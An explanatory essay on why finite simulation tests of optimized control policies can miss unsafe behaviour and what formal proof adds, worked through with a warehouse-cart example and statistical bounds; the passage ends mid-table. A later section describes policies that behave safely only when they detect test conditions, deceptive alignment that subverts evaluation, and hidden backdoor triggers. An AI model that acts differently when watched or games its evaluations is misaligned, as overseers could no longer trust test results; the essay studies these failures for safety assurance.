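# Optimized policies and finite simulation tests: what testing misses and what proof adds

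## Policies, simulated tests and proofs

In reinforcement learning and control engineering, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The agent may be a warehouse robot, a car or a program that balances an electricity grid. The policy is often a neural network whose parameters an optimization algorithm has adjusted until the agent scores well. Before deploying a policy, its developers want evidence that it will not do something dangerous. Given a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings, they can run the policy in many simulated situations and look for dangerous behavior, or they can try to prove that such behavior cannot occur in any situation the description allows. The choice matters most when an optimizer has shaped the policy, because optimizers select for high scores, and a policy that behaves safely only in the situations tested may score very well.

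### The basic terms

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. The agent may see all of it or only a part, and the policy turns what the agent sees into an action. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. An episode begins in a state drawn at random from a start-state distribution. The agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. This sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, or rollout. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward averaged over rollouts. This average can be high even if a few rollouts go very badly, so developers have reason to check safety separately.

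*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful definitions for that check. Its seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper proposes a family of approaches in which every AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components.

The world model describes how states change in response to actions. It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the right probabilities. For example, a model of a person can include several ways the person might behave without assigning them probabilities, and the policy has to be safe against all of them. A simulator is a world model that one can run.

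The safety specification is a formal statement of which behaviour or outcomes are acceptable. In the paper's notation, it assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy never causes a collision. A reward can grow without limit, but Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to have a maximum so that a policy can satisfy it completely, which relieves the pressure to optimize further.

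The verifier is the procedure that computes or estimates this number. The system passes if the result falls in a permissible range.

Most interesting specifications need the world model. Without one, a verifier can check only how a policy's outputs relate to its inputs, and whether "turn left" is safe depends on where the vehicle ends up. The guarantee therefore depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues make the simple estimate that, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The same errors affect tests in a simulator, so a comparison of testing with proof can use the same model for both and largely ignore these errors.

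### A warehouse cart

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two kinds of evidence with numbers. A cart has to carry a load to the far side of a shelf, starting from one of 1,000,000 equally likely positions. From each position it can go round the shelf or cut the corner, which is faster but breaks a rule on minimum clearance. A policy for this cart is a list of a million choices, one for each starting position, although in practice a neural network would encode the list. The reward is for speed, and the specification requires that the cart never break the clearance rule. The world model is exact and deterministic, so the same choice from the same position always has the same result.

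The developers use a fixed suite of 10,000 starting positions whenever they train, compare or select policies. The suite covers 1% of the possible starts. The other 990,000 are untested states.

If a policy completes the whole suite without breaking the rule, the developers can report no violation in 10,000 rollouts. Those rollouts don't show whether the policy would break the rule from the other 990,000 positions, unless some further argument connects those positions to the ones in the suite. With a proof, the developers could report no violation from any starting position. Logicians call this a universally quantified statement because it covers every member of a stated set.

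Dalrymple (2024) draws the same contrast for large AI models in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Evaluators ask a model a finite set of questions and estimate from a sample of its answers how often it behaves unsafely. They can show that a problem exists this way, but if they find none, they have learned very little about prompts outside their set. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible initial conditions. The guarantee may still be probabilistic, allowing a small chance of an unsafe trajectory, as long as the limit on that chance holds under every condition in the family.

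The developers could run the cart from all 1,000,000 starts, and because nothing in its world is random, finding no failures would be a proof. A real cart's position, speed and load vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and no finite number of rollouts can cover them all. A proof for a real cart therefore has to reason about whole sets of states at once.

### What N clean rollouts support

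We can still learn a good deal from tests that cover only a sample of possible rollouts. Let *p* be the probability that a policy breaks the specification in a randomly drawn rollout. The policy passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^N.

The developers do not know *p*. They know only that the policy passed all *N* tests, and they want to rule out values of *p* that would have made this result very unlikely. Let δ be the risk of error they will accept, say 0.05 for 95% confidence. Since 1 − *p* is never larger than e^(−*p*), the chance of a clean record is at most e^(−*pN*). This falls below δ as soon as *p* exceeds ln(1/δ)/*N*. So *N* clean tests support the claim

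*p* ≤ ln(1/δ) / *N*, with confidence 1 − δ.

For 10,000 clean tests and 95% confidence, ln(20) is about 3.0, so the bound is 0.0003, or 300 of the warehouse's million starting positions. A policy that cuts the corner from 300 positions would pass 10,000 random tests about one time in twenty, so passing them all does not rule it out at this confidence level. Policies with more unsafe positions would pass less often.

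Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases the bound on the failure rate only from 0.0003 to about 0.0007. Lowering the bound substantially takes many more tests, because it is inversely proportional to the number of tests. To support a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, the developers would need about three million clean rollouts, three times as many as the cart has starting positions.

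Medical statisticians have long used this reasoning. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound, 1 − δ^(1/*N*), which is almost the same number for large *N*. One of its examples concerns cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a common starting dose. If seven patients receive an added protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the investigators can be 90% confident that the true rate is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against calling a treatment harmless because no harm appeared in a small study.

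The same caution applies to an example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues), which states that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If each mile counts as one test, the formula gives about 63% confidence in that claim. Reaching 95% would take roughly three million miles without an intervention.

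The bound also requires the tests to be independent draws from the same distribution of situations that the policy will meet in use. This condition can fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may begin to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, and the miles already driven without a failure would then come from traffic that no longer exists. The policy must also be final before anyone draws the tests, and tests drawn this way are called fresh tests. The cart's fixed suite is not fresh, because the developers use it to choose the policy, and an optimizer can then fit the policy to those 10,000 positions in particular.

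### The verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues treat both testing and proof as verifiers and place them on the same scale, from 0 to 10, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked as intended.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can audit the results and compare systems |
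| 3 | Fills in a test template with random values to reach more cases |
| 4 | Sends inputs to the system and uses its responses to generate new inputs that may make it fail (black-box fuzzing) |
| 5 | Does the same while also looking at the system's internal states (white-box fuzzing) |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines this eventual coverage with white-box fuzzing, for example by searching the most worrying areas first |
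| 8 | Adds a formula for how much of the state space a run of finite length has covered |
| 9 | Gives an upper bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, including proofs that it is zero in the world model |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The cart's fixed suite is at Level 2. Drawing new starting positions at random for each policy would reach about Level 3. At Level 4, an automated adversary searches for positions from which the cart breaks the rule. In one such search, described in a tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab, an optimizer minimizes a measure of how close each trajectory comes to violating the specification, so the search moves towards failures rather than relying on chance. Running all one million starting positions would reach Level 9.

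The statistical bound derived above fits the scale less neatly. Unlike the lowest levels, it is quantitative, but it can be wrong one time in twenty, whereas a Level 9 bound must always hold.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept only Levels 8, 9 and 10 for strong guarantees. They argue that testers can miss serious failures however hard they look. They point out that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They still want tests to remain part of a wider portfolio, because methods that need few resources are available now and proofs often are not. They also do not insist on Level 10. People do not need to understand a long proof if they can trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

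The cut-off is not entirely firm. The paper's definition of a guaranteed-safe system allows guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation, and Dalrymple set the target of the ARIA programme at Levels 7 to 9. The programme included Level 7 because it had decided to consider estimates that become correct only in that limit, provided they are built using adversarial training. Such an estimate may still be wrong when somebody relies on it, so Level 7 is closer to very thorough testing than to proof.

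### Goodhart's law and the three positions

The dispute over these methods centers on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimizes it. For the cart, the number of clean runs in the suite stands for safety from all million positions. That number is a fair measure of safety unless somebody has fitted the policy to the suite, which makes it a poor one.

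The law applies to specifications too. A formal definition of harm is usually a proxy for something harder to state, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy which matches human judgement in ordinary situations can stop matching it under optimization. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system it governs is good at planning. The cart's clearance rule presumably exists to protect people and goods, but a policy might obey the rule from every position and still endanger them in some other way. Satisfying the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose is called specification gaming.

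One position is to test better. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) observes that formal verification may be impossible for complex systems, and reviews methods that search a simulator for failures and estimate how probable they are. A second position is to prove safety over all states. Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The third position is that proof only moves the exploitation from the tests to the specification. Ammann gives this worry some support in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 restatement of the ARIA programme's thesis, which accepts that as verification grows, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

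## The case that finite simulation fails under optimization

An optimizer can turn even a sensible set of simulated tests into a poor guide to safety. This can happen in at least five ways, which need separate treatment because they have different remedies. Two of them are much easier to fix than the rest.

### Memorizing a fixed suite

Suppose the developers of the warehouse cart use an optimizer to find the policy with the highest average speed over all 1,000,000 starting positions, and reject any policy that breaks the clearance rule from any of the 10,000 starts they test. Cutting the corner is faster but breaks the rule, and it gets a policy rejected only if it happens from a tested start. The best-scoring policy therefore goes round the shelf from the 10,000 tested starts and cuts the corner from the other 990,000, so it passes every test but violates the rule from 99% of starting positions.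 The optimizer has worked correctly, because this policy is the exact solution to the problem the developers set.

If they measured speed only on the suite, the result would be less extreme but still bad. Choices from untested positions would not affect the score, so 2^990,000 policies would tie for first, and only one of them goes round from every position. A policy picked at random from the tie would cut the corner from about half of the untested positions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the general point about machine learning that vastly more predictors agree with a finite sample than are correct.

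A neural network can encode the bad policy. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can represent any function on *n* data points with *d* coordinates each. If two coordinates describe the cart's position, about two million weights are enough to store an arbitrary choice for each of the million starts. The theorem does not show that training would find those weights.

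The same problem occurs in simulators with chance events. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013) describe a policy-search method they first presented in 2000. It draws scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and all the random numbers the simulator will use during the run. Every policy is tested on the same scenarios, so each policy has a fixed score, and an ordinary optimizer can search for policies that score higher.

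Ng and Jordan also give an example in which this fails completely. An agent chooses among infinitely many actions, each of which gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy has a true value of 0. The simulator converts random numbers into rewards differently for each action. Ng and Jordan design the conversion so that, for any finite list of random numbers, some action gives +1 for every number on the list. The policy that always takes this action scores 1 on the suite. Drawing more scenarios does not help, because such an action exists for any finite number of them.

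Their other results are more encouraging. When the agent has finitely many actions and the class of policies is simple enough, a moderate number of scenarios gives accurate scores for all policies in the class at once. In one experiment, they used thirty scenarios to tune policies with thirty adjustable weights for riding a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometer away. Ten such policies then made fifty new rides each, and the longest of the 500 rides covered about 1.07 kilometers. Earlier work with the same simulator had reported rides of about seven kilometers. The danger in reusing scenarios therefore comes from a policy class flexible enough to treat the tested scenarios as special cases, such as the cart's list of a million separate choices, and not from the reuse itself.

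### Choosing among many policies

Developers usually train several policies with different network sizes, reward weights and random seeds, run each one on the suite and keep the best. This selection weakens the evidence even if no policy has memorized anything.

A policy that breaks the rule from 1,000 of the million positions has a failure rate of 0.001 and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 random tests. If the developers try a million such policies, they can expect about 45 to pass by chance, and they will deploy one of those.

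The statistical bound for a single policy needs an extra term to allow for this. Let *K* be the number of candidates, and suppose the developers fix the list of candidates before they draw the *N* tests. A candidate whose failure rate exceeds ε passes every test with probability at most e^(−ε*N*). The chance that at least one of the *K* candidates does so is at most *K* times as large, or *K*e^(−ε*N*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

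*p* ≤ (ln *K* + ln(1/δ)) / *N*, with confidence 1 − δ.

Zhang (2019), in *The PAC learning model*, derives the same formula for classifiers that make no errors on their training data. With *K* = 1,000,000 candidates, *N* = 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, ln *K* is about 13.8 and ln(1/δ) about 3.0, so the bound is 16.8/10,000, or about 0.0017, compared with 0.0003 for a single policy. In the warehouse example, the developers can now say with the same confidence that at most about 1,700 positions are unsafe, where the limit was previously 300. About 56,000 tests would restore the original bound, which is a modest number for a million candidates.

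The bound is much weaker for neural networks. An optimizer that adjusts a network's weights chooses among all possible settings of those weights, so *K* has to count them all. If a computer stores each weight in 64 bits, each weight adds 64 × ln 2, or about 44, to ln *K*. With 10,000 tests, the bound exceeds 1 once the network has 226 weights, which makes it useless as a limit on a probability. For a network with a million weights, it is about 4,400. Zhang points out that the bound becomes vacuous for networks with many more parameters than training examples.

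A policy with a vacuous bound may still be safe, and more refined arguments can sometimes show that it is. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) replaces ln *K* with a measure of how far training has moved the policy from a starting distribution that the developers chose in advance, so even a huge network gets a small penalty if it has moved only a little. If the measured distance is 100, for example, having no failures in 10,000 training environments limits the average failure rate to about 1.1% at 95% confidence. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, obtained non-vacuous bounds for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used method for training neural policies, on several continuous control tasks. These results show that statistical bounds can be informative even for large networks trained and scored on the same data. But for a dangerous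 failure, most people would want a limit far below 1% on the average rate.

The count *K* also depends on how much the developers learn from each round of testing. Suppose they see only "pass" or "fail", revise the policy after each failure and stop at the first pass. They could then have tried only one sequence of policies, so 1,000 attempts count as *K* = 1,000 and the bound is about 0.001. If they see the exact number of violations after each attempt and use it to guide the next revision, each attempt can branch in 10,000 directions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, treats such cases by counting every predictor in the resulting tree, which raises the bound for 1,000 attempts to about 0.92.

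Limited feedback may explain why reusing test data often does less damage than feared. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a leaderboard for machine learning competitions that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. The paper suggests that analysts who use test data only to check for such improvements unknowingly imitate this mechanism. By contrast, an optimizer that trains directly on the suite receives detailed information about every scenario.

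### Backtests of trading strategies

Finance offers a well-documented case of selection on reused tests. A trading strategy is a policy for buying and selling, and analysts evaluate it by simulating it on historical prices, which is called a backtest. There is only one price history, so all candidate strategies are tested on the same data. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu (2014) worked out how misleading the winning strategy's record can be.

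The Sharpe ratio measures a strategy's performance as its average return above a risk-free investment, divided by the variability of that return. A strategy that earns no more on average than the risk-free investment has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year of data varies around zero with a standard deviation of about one. An analyst who tries ten independent strategies of this kind can expect the best to show a ratio of 1.57, even though its true ratio is still zero. An analyst who tries 128, the number of combinations of seven on-off settings, can expect the best to show more than 2.6.

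Longer histories help, but an analyst who tries more strategies needs more data. Bailey and colleagues show that fewer than 2 ln *K* / *E*² years of data are enough to keep the expected best ratio of *K* worthless strategies to *E*. The ln *K* appears for much the same reason as in the bound for the cart. With five years of data, an analyst who tries more than 45 independent strategies should expect to find one with a ratio of at least 1 by luck.

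Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices from a random walk, which contains no pattern to exploit. They then tested 8,800 trading rules, each specifying a business day of the month to buy, a number of days to hold, and a loss limit that would trigger an early sale. The best rule was to buy on the eleventh business day and hold for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a standard test that did not account for the other 8,799 rules gave a less than 1% probability that its true ratio was below zero.

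In a pure random walk, picking the strategy with the best backtest is useless but harmless, since that strategy is no worse than the rest. But market prices can tend to drift back after a run in one direction, and then the strategy that did best in the backtest tends to do worse than average later. Bailey and colleagues found a strongly negative relation between backtest and later performance in simulations of such prices. The cart resembles this case because cutting the corner improves a policy's score but makes it less safe.

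They also complain that analysts almost never report how many strategies they tried, and without that count nobody can judge the winning strategy's record. Readers would need the same count to interpret an optimized policy's clean test record, but it is harder to supply because a single training run may search through an enormous number of settings.

### Adding failures to the suite

If developers find a position from which the cart breaks the rule, adding it to the suite and retraining barely improves the memorizing policy. The new best policy goes round from 10,001 positions and cuts the corner from the other 989,999, so the violation rate falls from 99% to 98.9999%. Retraining sacrifices only as much speed as the new test requires, so the policy still cuts the corner from every untested position.

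Optimizing against the test suite produces the safe policy only if every unsafe policy with a higher score fails at least one test. In the warehouse, for each position there is a policy that cuts the corner from there and goes around from everywhere else. That policy is slightly faster than the safe one, and only a test from that position will reject it, so the developers would have to add all million positions to the suite.

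*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (Lauer, 2023) gives a geometric example of the same effect in a smoother setting. A design must lie inside a circle, but the designer enforces this only by requiring it to stay on the inner side of a random sample of the circle's tangent lines. In Lauer's illustration, a solution satisfies all five sampled constraints but lies outside the circle, and it would violate 20% of the tangent lines that could have been sampled.

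The solution ends up there because the sampled lines form a polygon around the circle, and an optimizer pushing in one direction stops at a corner of the polygon. If the designer adds one of the violated lines, it cuts off that corner and creates two new ones, both still outside the circle. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a paper on scheduling power plants, calls such a line a support scenario, meaning that removing it would change the optimal solution. The optimum lies on the boundaries set by its support scenarios, and the optimizer will next exploit any weakness in the tests just beyond them.

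Patching the circle makes progress because each new corner is closer to the edge than the one it replaces. For problems with a suitable structure, engineers can calculate how many randomly drawn constraints are enough. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) uses the result that (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + *n*) constraints keep the probability of violation below ε with confidence 1 − β, where *n* is the number of design variables. For a violation rate of 0.001 at 95% confidence, this formula gives about 26,000 constraints for a design with ten variables and about two million for one with a thousand. Lauer shows that for a broad class of problems, the number need not grow directly with the number of variables if the solution satisfies every sampled constraint with some margin.

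The cart has no such structure, because its choice at one position doesn't affect its choice at another. A real neural policy is probably in between. Training it to go round from one position will usually change what it does from nearby positions, so one patch may repair many failures. Patching moves the policy to the nearest loophole when the policy is flexible enough to make an exception for each patch and those exceptions increase its reward.

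Bailey and colleagues describe the same habit among analysts, who see which trades lost money in the backtest and add settings that remove them. After a few rounds, the strategy profits from features of that price history that may be rare elsewhere.

Memorization and selection cannot distort the results of fresh tests, because those tests could not have influenced the choice of policy. The original bound, ln(1/δ)/*N*, therefore applies again, no matter how many policies were tried or how many weights the network has. The memorizing cart looks like the most alarming example, but it is also among the easiest to catch, since it would pass one fresh test with probability 1 in 100 and two with probability 1 in 10,000. The other three mechanisms can survive fresh tests.

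### Scenarios that shift after testing

If deployment draws scenarios differently from the tests, how badly can a policy with a clean record on fresh tests fail? Let *t*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in testing and *d*(*x*) its probability in deployment. The density ratio *C* is the largest value of *d*(*x*)/*t*(*x*) over all scenarios, so *d*(*x*) is never more than *C* × *t*(*x*). Adding up the probabilities of all the scenarios in which the policy fails gives

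failure rate in deployment ≤ *C* × failure rate in testing.

With *C* = 1,000, a test failure rate of 0.0003 allows a deployment failure rate of up to 0.3. The cart can reach this limit. Suppose its 300 unsafe positions all lie in one remote aisle, and the tests choose uniformly among the million positions. The warehouse then moves its busiest products to that aisle, and each of the 300 positions becomes a thousand times more common. The cart now breaks the rule in 30% of its runs, although neither the policy nor the world model has changed. To keep the deployment limit at 0.0003 under such a shift, the developers would have needed ten million clean tests instead of 10,000.

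If some scenario can occur in deployment but never in testing, *C* is infinite and there is no limit. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of any empirical evaluation, because it has to assume that test inputs are similar enough to those in deployment. They expect this assumption to fail more often as powerful AI creates unprecedented situations.

Optimization can make the shift between test and deployment conditions more damaging. If a policy earns its reward in deployment but is penalized for violations only in tests, it gains the most relative to the penalty by breaking the rule in scenarios that are common in deployment and rare in testing. These scenarios have the highest ratio of deployment density to test density.

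Training can also narrow the range of states that a policy visits. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a simple maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. The agents learned one route for each color. Once on a route, an agent no longer needed to remember the signal because it could infer the color from its location. When the researchers added ice that made agents slip from one route to the other, performance dropped because the agents could no longer tell which goal was right. The slips followed paths that were possible in the original maze but that the trained agents had stopped taking. A tester who ran the agents in the original maze would have seen them take the same two routes and missed the problem. Suau and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalize, and nothing in the maze rewarded the agents for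 exploiting a gap in the tests. But the result shows that the policy helps determine which states a rollout examines.

### Choices by other agents

The density-ratio bound assumes that scenarios have probabilities, but a world model may leave some choices open. A model of the warehouse might allow a person to step into the aisle at any of 1,000 moments during a run, without assigning probabilities to those moments. To test the cart, the developers have to pick a moment for each run, and a random choice is natural. Suppose the cart hits the person only if they step out at one particular moment. Random tests will show a collision rate of about 0.001. Somebody who wants to cause a collision and has worked out that moment will succeed every time.

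No correct distribution existed for the testers to find. If the person can choose among ten movements at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences, and a dangerous one may be too rare for random sampling to hit. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem for AI systems that people will deliberately try to break. Without a strong guarantee, they argue, an attacker may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were.

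Other agents also react to the policy itself. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) use this fact to argue against validating self-driving cars in simulation. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. They want a fatality rate of one in a billion hours, a thousand times lower than their figure for human drivers. Confirming this rate on the road would take about thirty billion miles of driving, and in their view, changing a single line of planning code would mean starting again. Simulation seems to avoid this problem because virtual miles are quick to accumulate.

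Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that validating a simulator for one driving policy does not validate it for another. Suppose engineers have shown that, for a policy π, the accident rate in the simulator differs from the rate on real roads by less than 10^−9. They then replace π with an improved policy π′. With probability 10^−8, π′ does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. Since π never behaved this way, the engineers had no reason to check how the simulated drivers respond to it, and the simulator may show no accident. The true error for π′ is then about ten times the tolerance they established for π. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy.

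The argument shows that this failure is possible, but the paper calls it "rather likely" without measuring how often it happens. There is some reason to take it seriously, because an optimizer produces a new policy at every step of training and keeps those with the lowest simulated accident rates, including any whose accidents the simulator misses. However, the failure lies in the world model, and a proof about π′ in the same simulator would be wrong for the same reason. It is therefore a weakness of simulation as a whole more than of testing in particular. The case of the person in the aisle does show a weakness of testing in particular, because the world model there is correct and the tests still miss a choice that the model permits.

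### Policies that respond to signs of testing

Tests often differ from real use in some small and regular way. Suppose the cart's state includes its battery charge, and the test software always starts it with a full battery. A policy could go round the shelf whenever the battery was full at the start and cut the corner otherwise. Because this policy relies on one simple condition rather than a list of memorized positions, it would pass tests from any number of new positions, as long as the software kept filling the battery. In a warehouse where carts usually start with partly used batteries, it would break the rule most of the time.

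In terms of the density ratio, runs that start with a partly used battery have zero probability in testing, so *C* is infinite. The developers can fix this by varying the starting charge, but only if they realize that it distinguishes tests from real use. A complex simulator may contain many such clues, and an optimizer can use one that the developers have not noticed.

This can happen without any intent. If training rewards speed in ordinary runs and penalizes violations only in test runs, a policy that distinguishes them will score higher than one that does not. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry about a more deliberate version called deceptive alignment, in which a system recognizes features unique to the test environment and acts to subvert the evaluation. In the extreme case, somebody could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, that is cryptographically hard to detect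 without knowing it. Random tests would almost never include the trigger, but a proof over all inputs would have to cover it.

### Types of Goodhart effect

All five mechanisms break the link between the test record and safety, but in different ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of Goodhart effect, and the mechanisms fit them roughly as follows.

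| Type | How the measure and the goal come apart | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors | Choosing the luckiest of many policies |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the usual relation no longer holds | Memorizing the suite; violations placed where tests are rare |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes the relation | A new driving policy that alters how people drive |
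| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the measure | An attacker who picks the worst moment; deceptive alignment |

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. In their simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so the highest measurements tend to reflect both good quality and good luck. The winning backtest is an example where the high score comes entirely from luck.

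Extremal effects are harder to foresee, because studying ordinary policies would not reveal that a clean record means little for a policy an optimizer has fitted to the test suite. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly notes that typical outputs avoid the extremal effect, but optimizing too hard leads away from typical outputs.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal type with a planner who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills, which then slow the wind. The driving policy π′ is similar, because introducing it changes the traffic on which the engineers based their estimate. Not every case in this section fits the scheme. When a warehouse rearranges its stock for unrelated reasons and its cart begins to fail, the tests have become unrepresentative, but optimization did not cause the change.

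The types also don't determine how severe the damage will be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a model in which the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, better scores go with worse outcomes among the highest-scoring options. The cart is an example of this reversal, because the fastest of the policies that pass the suite breaks the rule most often.

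## The case for better testing

The developers of the warehouse cart made the elementary mistake of testing the policy on the same 10,000 starting positions they had used to choose it. Testing it on new positions would have revealed its flaws almost at once. Advocates of testing can argue that better-chosen tests would also have caught many of the other failures described so far. Most research on better testing deals with the harder problem of failures so rare that random tests seldom find them.

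### Fresh tests

Ten fresh tests are enough to detect the memorizing policy, because the probability that it passes them all is 10^−20, no matter how heavily it was optimized.

These tests need to be closed-loop rollouts, in which the policy's own actions determine which states come next. In an open-loop test, developers check the policy's choices in a fixed list of recorded states. If a different policy produced the recording, the list may leave out the states in which the new policy gets into trouble. Closed-loop rollouts from random starts sample the states that the new policy itself visits.

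Fresh tests also make detailed feedback harmless. Suppose the developers study every violation, revise the policy and draw a new batch of 10,000 starts for each attempt. Because they finish each policy before drawing its tests, the bound on the failure rate after 1,000 attempts is (ln 1,000 + ln 20)/10,000, or about 0.001. With one reused suite, the same feedback raised the bound to about 0.92. Each attempt requires 10,000 new rollouts, which developers with a fast simulator can often run.

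### Policies that fail rarely

A policy that cuts the corner from only 10 of the 1,000,000 positions has a failure rate of 0.00001 and about a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 fresh tests. Over ten million runs, a fleet of carts using this policy would break the clearance rule about 100 times. The developers would need about 300,000 fresh tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

Fresh tests still limit how many unsafe positions an optimizer can get past them. To get the most unsafe positions past 10,000 fresh tests on average, an optimizer would include about 100. A policy with 100 unsafe positions passes 37% of the time, and one with many more almost never passes. Switching from a fixed suite to fresh tests therefore reduces the likely number of unsafe positions from 990,000 to around a hundred.

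For some applications that is still far too many. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not deploy a car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident that its car crashes less often than that, the company would have to drive it at least 100 million miles without a crash.

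### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare failures more common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. The developers choose a test distribution that favors the scenarios they suspect. As before, *d*(*x*) and *t*(*x*) are the probabilities of scenario *x* in deployment and in testing. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the policy violates the specification in that scenario and 0 if it does not. After *N* tests, the estimated failure rate in deployment is

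estimate = (1/*N*) × the sum over all tests of *F*(*x*) × *d*(*x*)/*t*(*x*).

A violation counts for less if the developers made its scenario more common in testing than it will be in deployment. If scenario *x* has probability *t*(*x*) in testing and *d*(*x*) in deployment, a violation in it counts *d*(*x*)/*t*(*x*). The *t*(*x*) cancels when averaging over tests, so each test contributes on average the sum of *d*(*x*) × *F*(*x*) over all scenarios, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that the policy fails in *x*. That sum is the true failure rate. This requires only that every scenario in which the policy could fail in deployment has some chance of appearing in the tests.

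Suppose the cart's ten unsafe positions all lie in a cramped corner of the warehouse, and that corner contains 1,000 positions. The developers suspect the corner, so they draw half of their tests from it and half from the whole warehouse. Each corner position then comes up about 500 times as often as it will in deployment, so they give each violation there a weight of about 0.002. In 10,000 tests they can expect 50 violations, which gives the correct estimate of 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 0.00001. They would probably have seen no violations in 10,000 ordinary random tests.

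If the developers suspect the wrong corner, the unsafe positions come up half as often as in ordinary testing, and each violation has a weight of 2. About 95% of the time, they will see no violations and estimate a failure rate of zero. In most of the remaining cases, they will see one and estimate 0.0002, which is twenty times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but the developers run the evaluation only once.

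A clean record has some value even then. Because half of the tests cover the whole warehouse, no position is more than twice as common in deployment as in testing, so the density ratio is at most 2. With no violations in 10,000 tests, the upper limit on the deployment failure rate at 95% confidence is 0.0006, double the limit from ordinary fresh tests. If the developers had tested only the corner, they would have learned nothing about the other 999,000 positions from a clean record.

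### Learning where to look

Importance sampling therefore depends on a good guess about where the policy fails. Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a neural network to make that guess. Given a starting condition *x*, the network estimates the probability *f*(*x*) that the agent will fail from there. A good agent fails too rarely to provide training examples, so they used records of earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often while still learning.

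They used the predictor in two ways. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions from the ordinary distribution and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. They ran the agent only from the conditions they kept, and reweighted the results. If the predictor is perfect, using the square root provably gives the least variable estimate. Relative to its normal frequency, a starting condition with a 4% risk comes up twice as often as one with a 1% risk.

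They tried this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find a failure, as a median over five agents, and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Random testing | Testing with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
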